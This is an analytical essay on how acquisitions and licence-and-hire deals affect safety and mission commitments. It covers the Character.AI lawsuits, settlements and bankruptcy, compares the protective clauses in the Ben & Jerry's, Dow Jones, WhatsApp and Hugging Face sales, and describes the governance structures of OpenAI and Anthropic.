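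The remaining company was also small, with roughly 100 employees just after the founders left. By July 2025 it had about 70, according to *Here's how Character.AI's new CEO plans to address fears around kids' use* (Duffy, 2025).

Google had far more money and many more safety specialists than Character.AI. It also supplied the company's computing and ran one of the app stores that carried the app, so it could have demanded changes as a condition of either service. But it had no shares in Character.AI and no say in the app's design, and nothing in the published terms made it responsible for the users. The founders probably understood the original models better than anyone, but they now worked for Google on its models.

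### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. She argued that the app was defective and that the defendants had been negligent, failed to warn parents, and misled users into believing its characters were real people. She also wanted them to give up what they had gained from her son's subscription and data.

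In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway decided which claims could go ahead. At that stage of an American lawsuit, the judge must take the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so the ruling did not establish what Google had done or known.

The defendants mainly argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech barred the whole case. Conway agreed that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the output of its language model was speech. The defendants had compared the app to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a model express anything. They also argued that the law on defective products did not apply because the app was a service. Conway treated it as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' imitation of human mannerisms,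 but not for complaints about the ideas in a conversation.

Google also argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app and was only an investor and a supplier of services. But a company can be liable for somebody else's product if it supplied a defective part or knowingly helped the manufacturer do wrong, so the fact that Google didn't own Character.AI did not by itself rule out liability.

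Under Florida law, the maker of a component can be liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building the component into the finished product and this made the product defective. Conway said that Garcia's claim would fail if it rested only on Character.AI's use of technology like LaMDA's, which Google had made public. But Conway let the claim proceed because Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. Conway contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company had designed seats with the carmaker Saturn but had not taken a substantial part in building them into the cars.

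To sue Google for aiding and abetting, Garcia had to show that it actually knew about the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. On knowledge, Conway pointed to Google's alleged internal research on the dangers of LaMDA, including concerns employees raised around the time Google refused to release the model. On help, she pointed to the allegation that Google had tailored its cloud services to Character.AI's needs. She distinguished this from a 2023 case in which the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter aided terrorists by letting them post like everyone else.

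The finding on knowledge might have changed once the court examined the evidence more closely. Goldman pointed out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge could not yet consider what Google or Character.AI had done since 2021 to deal with the problem. If Google reasonably believed the problem was fixed, the claim could have failed later.

Conway's reasoning also gives companies a bad incentive. If researchers' written warnings can help prove that their employer knew a former colleague's product was dangerous, the employer's lawyers may tell them to write less down. But ignoring such warnings would be worse, because a company could then refuse to release a product it thought dangerous and sell chips, without legal risk, to someone who did release it. Google could have reduced its own risk by asking Character.AI for age checks before agreeing to supply it.

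Judge Conway came closest to addressing the 2024 licence when she considered whether Google had unfairly profited from the boy's data. Garcia argued that Google had benefited from access to models trained on users' conversations. Conway rejected this argument because Florida law required the boy to have conferred the benefit on Google directly. She allowed the claim to continue only because Garcia also alleged that Google had obtained the user data itself, which the evidence might later disprove. On this reasoning, a buyer that licenses only a model owes the people whose conversations trained it nothing for the benefit it receives.

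Garcia conceded that the court had no ordinary jurisdiction over Shazeer and De Freitas. She argued instead that they had dominated Character.AI so completely, and misused its separate legal status so badly, that the court should treat them and the company as one. Conway gave her 90 days to gather evidence on this, after which the founders could object again. Garcia dropped Alphabet from the case. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress outright.

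Google said it strongly disagreed with the ruling. Its spokesperson said in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* that Google and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

Even a complete victory for Garcia would not have settled who is responsible for the product after a licence-and-hire deal. Her son died five months before the deal, while Shazeer and De Freitas were still at Character.AI, and her case against Google rested mainly on LaMDA and the 2023 cloud contract. A teenager harmed in late 2025 would have been using an app whose founders had left and which relied increasingly on other companies' models. That would have made it harder to argue that Google had supplied a defective component.

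### The settlements of January 2026

Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, Google and both founders before the case reached trial, a court filing showed on 7 January 2026. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. The Florida filing described a settlement "in principle" that the parties still had to finalise, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*.

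The settlement terms are secret, so outsiders do not know how much the families received, whether Google paid any of it, or whether anyone agreed to change the app. No court decided whether Google had supplied a component or whether the founders were personally liable. Whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech also remains open. Other families can cite Conway's ruling, but other judges do not have to follow it.

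Google may have settled only to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so the agreement is not evidence that it was at fault. But Google had failed to get out of the case by arguing that Character.AI was a separate company, and it spent more than a year defending itself over an app it did not own.

### What changed for young users

The table sets the main safety measures beside what was happening to the company at the time.

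| When | Pressure on the company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Around August 2024 | The deal with Google; no lawsuit from Garcia yet | The app lost its rating as suitable for children of 12 and over |
| October 2024 to July 2025 | Lawsuits by Garcia and two other families; questions from lawmakers | A pop-up directing users who mention self-harm to a crisis line; a more restrictive model for under-18s; optional weekly emails to parents |
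| October 2025 | More lawsuits; a Senate hearing the month before; new chatbot laws in California | A ban on open-ended chats for under-18s |
| December 2026 | Bankruptcy; objections from state attorneys general | No accounts or data of under-18s to go to the app's buyer |

The change of age rating is the only measure taken around the time of the deal. Google's lawyers might have asked for it, but no published evidence connects the change to the deal, and Character.AI continued to market the app as safe for users aged 13 and over.

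The timing of the other changes fits the lawsuits much better. Character.AI added the crisis pop-up, the separate model and the parents' emails after Garcia sued, and these changes addressed some of her main complaints. The ban on teenagers' chats is harder to attribute. Garcia (2025) had testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee a month earlier, and California passed its laws on chatbots that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). In announcing the ban, the company cited questions people had raised about how teenagers should use the technology. Both the lawsuits and the threat of regulation probably led to the ban, and the company may also have wanted to limit future claims.

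The founders' departure may have indirectly helped bring about the ban. A company that has stopped trying to build AGI has less need for teenagers' conversations as training data, and Anand told CNN that he was focusing on entertainment and on trust and safety. But the ban came 14 months after the deal, and the published terms did not require it.

The measures before the ban left obvious gaps. After Garcia sued, Futurism found characters on the site open to minors that imitated sexual predators or encouraged eating disorders. In July 2025, Duffy found a character called "Therapist" that described itself as licensed, though it carried a disclaimer that it was not a real person. Pennsylvania later sued the company over chatbots that posed as doctors, and Texas investigated the company's claims about mental health, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its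 brand*.

Even the ban depends on the company knowing who is under 18. More than 2.1 million of its 21 million American accounts were registered with an age under 18, according to figures that state attorneys general took from court documents, reported in Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). Any children who registered as adults would add to that number.

### When the company runs out of money

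Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. CNA's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* reported that the company estimated its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million. Its latest chief executive, Colin Adams, spoke of "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", quoted in TheWrap's *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets*.

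In December, Character.AI chose a buyer for its app, brand and models: Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the venture fund Octave. Character.AI valued the bid at over $32 million, of which $24.7 million was cash. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of the technology and for some of Character.AI's legal claims. Together, the two bids come to about 2 percent of Character.AI's valuation in the Google deal. A Delaware bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

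Disney's part looks much like a smaller version of Google's 2024 deal. Disney had hired Anand as chief technology officer in September, a month before it bid for the licence. For the second time in just over two years, a larger company had hired Character.AI's leader and arranged to license its technology, while the app and its users stayed behind.

The bankruptcy makes it more important to know whether Google can be liable. According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI sought to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows. A buyer on those terms would not normally have to pay for harm the app had already caused. People with unsettled claims would have to share whatever money the company had left with its other creditors, and there might be very little. Google could easily pay a large judgment, but the January settlements ended the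 case that might have decided whether it had to.

Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer was committed to its "high safety and privacy standards". That assurance is about as vague as the ones that failed to support a fraud claim against Johnson & Johnson. The exclusion of under-18s' accounts is more specific, and a court could check it. Forty-two state attorneys general opposed the sale, objecting that the purchase contract did not require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data after the sale, Infobae reported. Some of the users' chats describe self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Character.AI replied that it was selling a working platform that the buyer would keep running, and that users' data had to be transferred for them to keep their characters and chat histories.

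### The Justice Department and the founders

The US Justice Department began looking into the Google deal in 2025. In May of that year, Sisco reported that the department was examining whether Google had structured the agreement to avoid a formal merger review. The department does not appear to have announced a case or an end to the inquiry. Like the CMA's review of the Inflection deal, the inquiry concerns competition, not who should have looked after the app's users.

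The department also has much less left to undo. Shazeer left for OpenAI less than two years after Google paid so much to get him back, and he now leads research on model architecture there, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*. De Freitas was still at Google when Duffy reported the settlements that January. If the department decided that Google should have notified it before the deal, it could still seek a fine, which might discourage other buyers. But it could hardly restore Character.AI as an independent developer of AI models, because the company has abandoned that work and is selling what remains.

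## Independence clauses in sales of other companies

Buyers' promises are much better documented for some sales in other industries than for DeepMind's. The sellers of an ice-cream maker, a newspaper publisher and a messaging app all obtained terms meant to protect something besides profit. Enough is now public to show who could enforce those terms and what happened when the buyer wanted to depart from them.

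### The board that Ben & Jerry's negotiated

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and the company became known for political causes as well as ice cream. In April 2000 it agreed to sell itself to Unilever, a large consumer-goods group, for $43.60 a share, or about $326 million. In a joint statement reported by Food Online (2000), the founders said they would have preferred to stay independent but hoped the company would "continue to expand its role in society" under Unilever.

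Unilever's merger agreement with Ben & Jerry's is public because Cohen (2022) submitted it to a federal court in a later lawsuit, in *Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits*. It created an 11-seat board, with seven seats for independent directors, two for nominees of the investment firm Meadowbrook Lane, one for Unilever and one for the chief executive. Each year the independent directors chose the candidates for their own seats, and Unilever, the only shareholder, had to elect them. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing. Independent directors therefore had a majority, whereas DeepMind's founders later negotiated over a board design that gave independent directors three of nine seats.

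The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for the integrity of its brand. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing a recipe, approving an advertisement or licensing the trademark if a majority reasonably decided that this would damage the brand's essential character. The clause on the social mission gave the board no such veto and required it only to "work together with" the chief executive.

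Unilever kept nearly all other powers. It could appoint and dismiss the chief executive after consulting a committee of directors in good faith, and it had the final say on the annual business plan. One clause gave it primary responsibility for finance, operations and anything the section did not allocate to the board, which economists would call an owner's residual control rights.

The agreement was more precise about charity. For at least ten years, Ben & Jerry's had to give away $1.1 million a year, increased in proportion to both the rise in American producer prices since 1999 and the growth in the volume of ice cream sold. If prices had doubled and volume had tripled, it would have owed $6.6 million a year. The board decided how much of this went to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a separate charity. After ten years the payments were to continue unless the foundation's work stopped being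 "reasonably acceptable to Unilever".

### Who could enforce it

Food Online reported in 2000 that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it violated the agreement. The final text gave them much narrower rights to sue. Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, acting together, could enforce the terms on staff benefits, bonuses and jobs, the company's presence in Vermont, and a $5 million fund for socially minded businesses. Any sitting director could sue over the improper removal or appointment of a director, and so could a nominee whom Unilever refused to elect.

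Only the parties to the agreement could enforce its clauses on the social mission and the brand. Those parties were two Unilever subsidiaries and Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever was about to own. The founders had negotiated carefully over who would sit on the board, but had taken much less care over who could sue if Unilever ignored the board.

The agreement was stronger on remedies. The parties agreed in advance that any breach would cause irreparable damage and that a court could order the breaching party to perform the contract. In principle, a party that won in court would not be limited to damages.

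### The dispute over the West Bank

For about two decades, the arrangement gave Ben & Jerry's a great deal of freedom. Greenfield later wrote that the company had spoken out for peace and human rights for more than 20 years under Unilever, and he gave the merger agreement much of the credit (Fortune, 2025).

The first conflict to reach a court began in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Israel's government and American states that punish boycotts of Israel pressured Unilever. In June 2022, Unilever sold the Israeli business and the local brand rights to the licensee there, who kept selling in the West Bank.

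The board sued the following week in the company's name. The *Complaint in Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc* (2022) described the case as a dispute about the board's autonomy. Unilever answered that it was responsible for financial and operational decisions. Both sides could find support in the agreement, because selling the right to use a brand in one country is a financial transaction that also affects the brand. The wording of the veto didn't help the board, because it covered actions by the chief executive and Unilever had made the sale itself.

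In August 2022 Judge Andrew Carter refused to block the sale because he thought the harm the board feared was too speculative, even though both sides had agreed in a clause that any breach would be irreparable. The parties settled that December, so no court ruled on which of them had the right to make the decision.

### How the independent directors lost their seats

The board sued again in November 2024. It accused Unilever of censoring statements on the war in Gaza, suppressing planned criticism of Donald Trump and forcing out a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denied the censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily. The agreement allowed Unilever to replace the chief executive after a good-faith consultation, which gave it considerable power over the mission even though the board was formally responsible for it.

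Greenfield left the company in September 2025, saying that its independence was gone. Unilever was by then separating its ice-cream business. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) notes that this plan had already made people wonder what would happen to the mission. That December the business became the Magnum Ice Cream Company, and Unilever kept 19.9 percent of the shares. The merger agreement binds each side's successors, so the promises should have survived the change of owner.

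Soon afterwards, three Ben & Jerry's directors lost their seats under a new nine-year term limit that applied retroactively. They included the chair, Anuradha Mittal, who had joined the board in 2008 and so had reached the limit in 2017. By late January 2026, six of the eight directors had left, and the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

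Whether this broke the agreement depends partly on what counts as removing a director. The agreement's section on the board contains no term limit. It bars "Ineligible Directors", but defines them as people who were on the board when the company was sold and who tried to undermine the sale. It also obliges Unilever to elect whomever the independent directors nominate. On a plain reading, an owner that can add grounds for ineligibility can get rid of any director despite the ban on removals.

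BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reported Unilever's position that the changes were a lawful application of the governance rules. Term limits are common, and Britain's corporate governance code treats more than nine years on a board as a possible threat to a director's independence. A board that chooses its own members for decades is accountable to nobody, and the company's owner has a legitimate interest in some turnover. But Magnum could have asked the independent directors to nominate new people. Instead, it applied the limit retroactively during a lawsuit, removing several of the people who were suing.

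Magnum also accused Mittal herself of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). The Ben & Jerry's Foundation replied in *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026) that the accusers had not identified the remarks or the people she had supposedly made them to. Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026) reported that Mittal sued Unilever in March, alleging that it had tried to intimidate her into leaving. Nothing published so far settles who is right. If the accusations are true, they expose a weakness in the founders' design, because only Mittal's fellow independent directors could have asked Unilever to remove her.

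At about the same time, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation stopped receiving funds that had already been approved, and in December 2025 it asked to join the lawsuit (McQuiston, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*). Magnum told Reuters that it was fully committed to funding the foundation (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). In July 2026 the foundation said its operations were at risk, and Magnum again said it was "firmly committed" (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

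### The ruling of August 2026

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. In his view, the "plain meaning" of the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) reported that the dismissed claims included those about political speech.

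The two claims that survived in full concern $4.5 million that Unilever allegedly failed to pay under the 2022 settlement, including $2 million for Palestinian almond farmers. Castel also let the directors challenge the new eligibility rules. The remaining case is therefore about money and board seats, the subjects on which the agreement and the settlement were most specific. Castel ruled that these plaintiffs could not hold Unilever to account for the social mission in court, without finding that the company had respected it.

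Five days later Ben & Jerry's named three new directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation entirely. Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly and was undermining the mission's independence, while a spokesperson said the appointments gave the company the governance that the merger agreement required (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). In October the founders were exploring a plan to separate Ben & Jerry's from Magnum and give its employees shares. Magnum, which would have to agree, says the brand is "not for sale" (Mint, *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*). None of the board's five members was an independent director from before the dispute.

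Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026) reported that corporate lawyers have begun to ask whether the structure was ever built to last. Twenty years is a long time for any promise in a sale, and an AI lab's founders might gladly accept that, but for most of that period Ben & Jerry's politics caused Unilever little trouble. Once they caused more, Ben & Jerry's board could delay and embarrass Unilever but could not get a court to rule on the mission.

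### The Dow Jones committee

The Bancroft family controlled Dow Jones, the publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, through shares that carried most of the votes. In 2007 Rupert Murdoch's News Corp offered about $5 billion for the company. Some family members feared that Murdoch would interfere with the news. He had promised independence to *The Times* of London in 1981, but its editor, Harold Evans, resigned under pressure about a year later.

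The family and News Corp agreed on a special committee of five outsiders. News Corp needed the committee's approval to appoint or dismiss the *Journal*'s managing editor, the editor of its opinion pages or the managing editor of Dow Jones Newswires. The committee was meant to fill its own vacancies, and it could reportedly go to court or publish its objections in the *Journal*. It did not control the newspaper's budget, the number of reporters or the choice of publisher.

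This promise was narrower than the one to Ben & Jerry's, and in some ways better. It was easier to verify, because anyone can check whether a named editor still has a job without interpreting a social mission. The committee also had its own right to act, so it did not need permission from a company that News Corp owned.

The committee's first test came in April 2008, four months after the sale closed. Marcus Brauchli, whom the previous owners had chosen as managing editor, resigned with a reported payment of several million dollars. The committee learned of this after he had agreed to go. It complained publicly that News Corp should have told it earlier, but Brauchli said he had no complaint about interference in the news, and the committee didn't sue. In May it approved his successor, Robert Thomson, a former editor of *The Times* whom Murdoch had already made the *Journal*'s publisher.

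News Corp had not dismissed Brauchli, so on a strict reading the committee had nothing to veto. An editor who knows the owner wants someone else can fight to keep a job that will become unpleasant or take money to leave. A lab that relies on its founder's position has the same weakness, because the buyer can persuade the founder to leave without breaking a promise to keep him. Although the committee could not have made Brauchli want to stay, it could have closed the gap by insisting on approving any departure, including a resignation, and refusing to approve a successor until it had questioned everyone involved.

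### WhatsApp's promise of privacy

In February 2014, Facebook announced that it would buy the messaging app WhatsApp for $19 billion. WhatsApp had hundreds of millions of users but lost $138 million in 2013 on revenue of about $10 million. Its founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, disliked advertising and collected little data. Koum told users that he would not have joined Facebook if it had meant changing WhatsApp's values.

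Users could not easily enforce that assurance themselves, but in April 2014 the FTC wrote to both companies that WhatsApp had to keep its privacy promises after the sale, and that breaking them could count as deceiving consumers. When founders make a promise in public, consumer-protection officials have something to hold the buyer to. DeepMind's founders lost that advantage by keeping their terms with Google secret.

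Acton told Forbes in 2018 that the founders also had a contract clause that let them receive all their Facebook shares at once if Facebook started "implementing" ways of making money from WhatsApp without their consent. Otherwise, they would have received the shares in instalments over four years.

In August 2016 WhatsApp changed its terms so that it could share users' phone numbers and other account data with Facebook, partly to improve advertising. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of having their data used for ads. Messages stayed private because WhatsApp had finished introducing end-to-end encryption that April, so even the company could not read them. The encryption protected users better than the assurance did, since Facebook could not undo it by rewriting a policy.

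The European Commission had approved the purchase in 2014 after Facebook twice said that it could not reliably match WhatsApp and Facebook accounts automatically. In May 2017 the Commission found that this had been possible all along and that Facebook's staff knew it. It fined the company €110 million for supplying misleading information. Facebook said the errors were unintentional. The approval stood because the Commission had also considered what would happen if Facebook did combine the data. The fine was well under 1 percent of what Facebook had paid for WhatsApp, and it did not penalize Facebook for breaking Koum's promise to users.

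Acton left in September 2017 because he disagreed with Facebook's plans for advertising. He invoked the clause, but Facebook's lawyers said the company had only been exploring ways to make money and had not implemented any. Acton decided not to contest this and gave up shares worth about $850 million. Koum announced his departure the following April. WhatsApp began showing advertisements in one part of the app in 2025.

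Even a better-worded clause might not have deterred Facebook. It had already agreed to give WhatsApp's founders those shares if they stayed, so paying early would have added little expense, though it would have removed a reason for them to stay. In the Auris case, by contrast, Johnson & Johnson owed the earn-out only if it met the targets. The WhatsApp clause would also have made it easier for the founders to leave just when users most needed someone inside Facebook to object.

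### Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. According to *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026), the price is about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million.

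Nvidia's chief executive promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) that the site would stay open to models "from every model builder", continue to support different clouds and different makers' chips, and not require developers to use Nvidia's hardware. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he and his co-founders would stay and run an independent, neutral platform inside Nvidia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia pays $16.4b for Hugging Face*.

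Delangue had reason to want such a promise. A year earlier he had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, and he has called the concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI" (Lilly, *It's Official*, 2026).

The announcement mentions no independent board, end date or penalty. A blog post is not normally a contract with the site's 18 million users, so they probably could not sue over it. Regulators might be able to act if the post turned out to be deceptive. The purchase agreement may contain more, but its terms are not public.

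The wording also leaves Nvidia able to favor its own chips. Suppose a developer wants to run a popular model on a chip from AMD, an Nvidia competitor. Hugging Face could allow this but take four months to fix a software fault that it would have fixed within a day on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia would not have required developers to use its hardware, and it could still say that the site supported AMD's.

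For now Nvidia has a good reason to keep its word. Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models* points out that the site's value depends on bringing different parts of the AI community together, and that developers could take their models elsewhere. Huang has also said that growth in open models is good for Nvidia, presumably because people need chips to run them. Nvidia would have less reason to keep its word if developers came to depend on the site too heavily to leave.

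The deal still needed regulators' approval when Nvidia announced it, and no public dispute has tested the promise since. Competition authorities could strengthen the promise by making neutrality a condition of the sale, because they care whether a dominant chipmaker favours its own products. China set similar conditions when it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company, in 2020, and in 2025 its regulator preliminarily found that Nvidia had broken them.

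A promise of openness can conflict with a safety mission. For example, a strict duty to host every builder's models would make it harder for Hugging Face to remove a model that helped people make weapons.

### Comparing the four sales

| | Ben & Jerry's | Dow Jones | WhatsApp | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Directors can sue over board seats, but not over the mission on the company's behalf | The committee, reportedly | Founders, over their own shares; regulators, over misleading statements | Probably only regulators, unless the contract says more |
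| Clarity | Precise on seats, vague on the mission | Precise on three jobs, silent on budgets | Vague on privacy; "implementing" was open to dispute | Clear that Nvidia's chips are optional, silent on subtler favouritism |
| Remedy | Court orders, agreed in advance | Reportedly court action or published objections | Early shares for the founders; fines for Facebook | None announced |
| Funding | A formula for charity; the owner decides the business plan | The owner sets the budget | The owner pays | The owner will pay |
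| Buyer's power to replace overseers | Forbidden, but new eligibility rules ended three directors' terms | Limited, as the committee was to fill its own vacancies | No overseers | No overseers announced |

In the three older sales, the buyer got what it wanted by doing something slightly different from what the clause prohibited. Ben & Jerry's owner could not remove directors, but they became ineligible to serve. News Corp needed approval to dismiss an editor, but he could resign without it. The clause in Facebook's purchase stopped it from implementing a plan to make money but not from exploring one, which it did. Lawyers could have prohibited each of these moves had they foreseen them, but a buyer's lawyers would then have looked for another. A clause is harder to evade if it protects a result, such as a board majority chosen by the previous independent directors, than if it prohibits one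 way of changing that result.

Standing to sue seems to have mattered more than the number of board seats. Ben & Jerry's had the most powerful board of the four on paper, but its case shrank mainly because the directors could not sue for the company. A single sentence letting any independent director enforce the whole section at the owner's expense would probably have preserved more of the case. The founders had already obtained nearly the same right for Morgan and Furman on jobs and bonuses.

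### How closely an AI lab resembles them

Ben & Jerry's had a name its owner could not copy, an advantage few AI labs have. Unilever could have made an identical ice cream under another label, but many customers wanted Ben & Jerry's. A board that controls the name therefore controls something valuable. Suppose Tarn, the invented lab in Leeds, had an equally strong board, and the board refused to release a dangerous model. Tarn's parent company could leave every director in place, give next year's chips to another team and have that team build a similar model outside the board's authority. Customers who use the model through the parent's own products might never notice the change.

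Outsiders can also see what an ice-cream company says about Gaza, and Cohen could object publicly as soon as its statements changed. A lab's safety work is mostly invisible to outsiders, so if a lab stopped running a difficult test before each release, the public might find out only after an accident.

Newspapers and AI labs both depend on the judgment of skilled people. But a newspaper's readers see its product every day, and journalists at rival papers enjoy reporting on its failures. Reporters also don't need the owner's supercomputers, so a *Journal* editor who resigned could do much the same job elsewhere, as Brauchli did at the *Washington Post* within months.

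WhatsApp is the closest match of the three older cases. It made almost no money, relied on Facebook to pay for its growth, and became more valuable to Facebook when combined with Facebook's other products. DeepMind was in a similar position when Google began to build its business around Gemini. But data protection law protected WhatsApp's users, and European regulators could investigate Facebook without relying on the founders' contract. A lab's promise to test its models properly has had much less legal backing.

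For a lab that runs on its parent's computers, the clause most worth copying may be the formula for Ben & Jerry's charitable payments, which grew with both prices and sales. A lab could ask for a fixed share of all the AI chips that its parent buys or rents each year, so that its supply would keep up with the technology even if nobody could predict how the technology would change. The founders would have to leave out the original formula's condition, which let Ben & Jerry's owner stop paying after the first ten years if it reasonably disapproved of the foundation. A parent with that power over a lab's chips could withhold them whenever the lab's safety board got in the way.

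## Whether labs that stayed independent kept their safety commitments

Ben & Jerry's, WhatsApp and DeepMind were all acquired, so their histories cannot show what would have happened to their missions without a sale. Several leading AI labs have never been sold, and their conduct offers a rough comparison.

People who blame acquisitions for eroding safety missions assume that a lab's leaders would put safety ahead of revenue if left alone, that a buyer cares more about revenue, and that the sale lets the buyer act on that preference. They also assume that the lab would have kept its commitments if it had stayed independent. DeepMind's history gives some support to the assumptions about buyers, but none to the assumption about independent labs.

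At Davos, Hassabis expressed roughly the rival view that a rich parent protects a lab, while an independent lab has to persuade investors that it will earn their money back.

Anthropic's finances show how much an independent lab can need investors. It went public in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion at the offering price, and was valued at around $2 trillion on its first day of trading (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. That is about 18 years of revenue at the rate of its first nine months of 2026. The payments will be spread over years and revenue is growing very fast, but a company with those bills can't easily decide to sell less AI.

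A parent company's protection from commercial pressure also has limits. Google has its own shareholders and competitors, and by 2026 it was pressing DeepMind for better models. An acquired lab therefore faces the same kind of pressure as an independent one, but indirectly, through its parent's chief executive.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and later set up a for-profit business to raise money. In 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's oversight of that business. OpenAI sought to remove this safeguard without any demand from a buyer.

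The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it holds charitable assets, stopped the original plan by pressing the company to keep its non-profit in charge. In October 2025 both agreed, on conditions, not to oppose a revised plan. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns around a quarter of it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares that gives it the sole right to appoint directors and the power to remove them.

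OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires the foundation's written approval before the company changes its mission or sells material assets. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, so they cannot cite a duty to shareholders as a reason to reject an expensive precaution.

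The conditions also address who has standing to sue, the issue that ended most of the Ben & Jerry's lawsuit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She is neither an employee nor a shareholder of OpenAI. Both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court over the conditions, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, and neither OpenAI nor California can end their agreement alone.

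However, an attorney general has concerns besides AI safety. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before moving its headquarters out of the state, just as it must before consenting to a change of control. The notice gives the attorney general time to investigate and sue, but no power to veto either step. The foundation's directors can also give up the special shares.

Most of those directors may also sit on the company's board, since the conditions require only two to serve on the foundation's board alone. One of those two is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the foundation had ever imposed its values on the business.

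The directors of OpenAI's non-profit used their power over the business in November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had the legal right to uphold the dismissal, but the company could have lost nearly all its staff if they had.

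### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. They wanted somebody other than investors to choose its directors, so in 2023 they gave a Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to choose part of the board. The Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The company chose the original trustees, and trustees choose their successors after consulting the company.

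*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust for Anthropic, described three ways to amend it. The trustees and stockholders could change it together. The trustees and directors could also change it together until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent.

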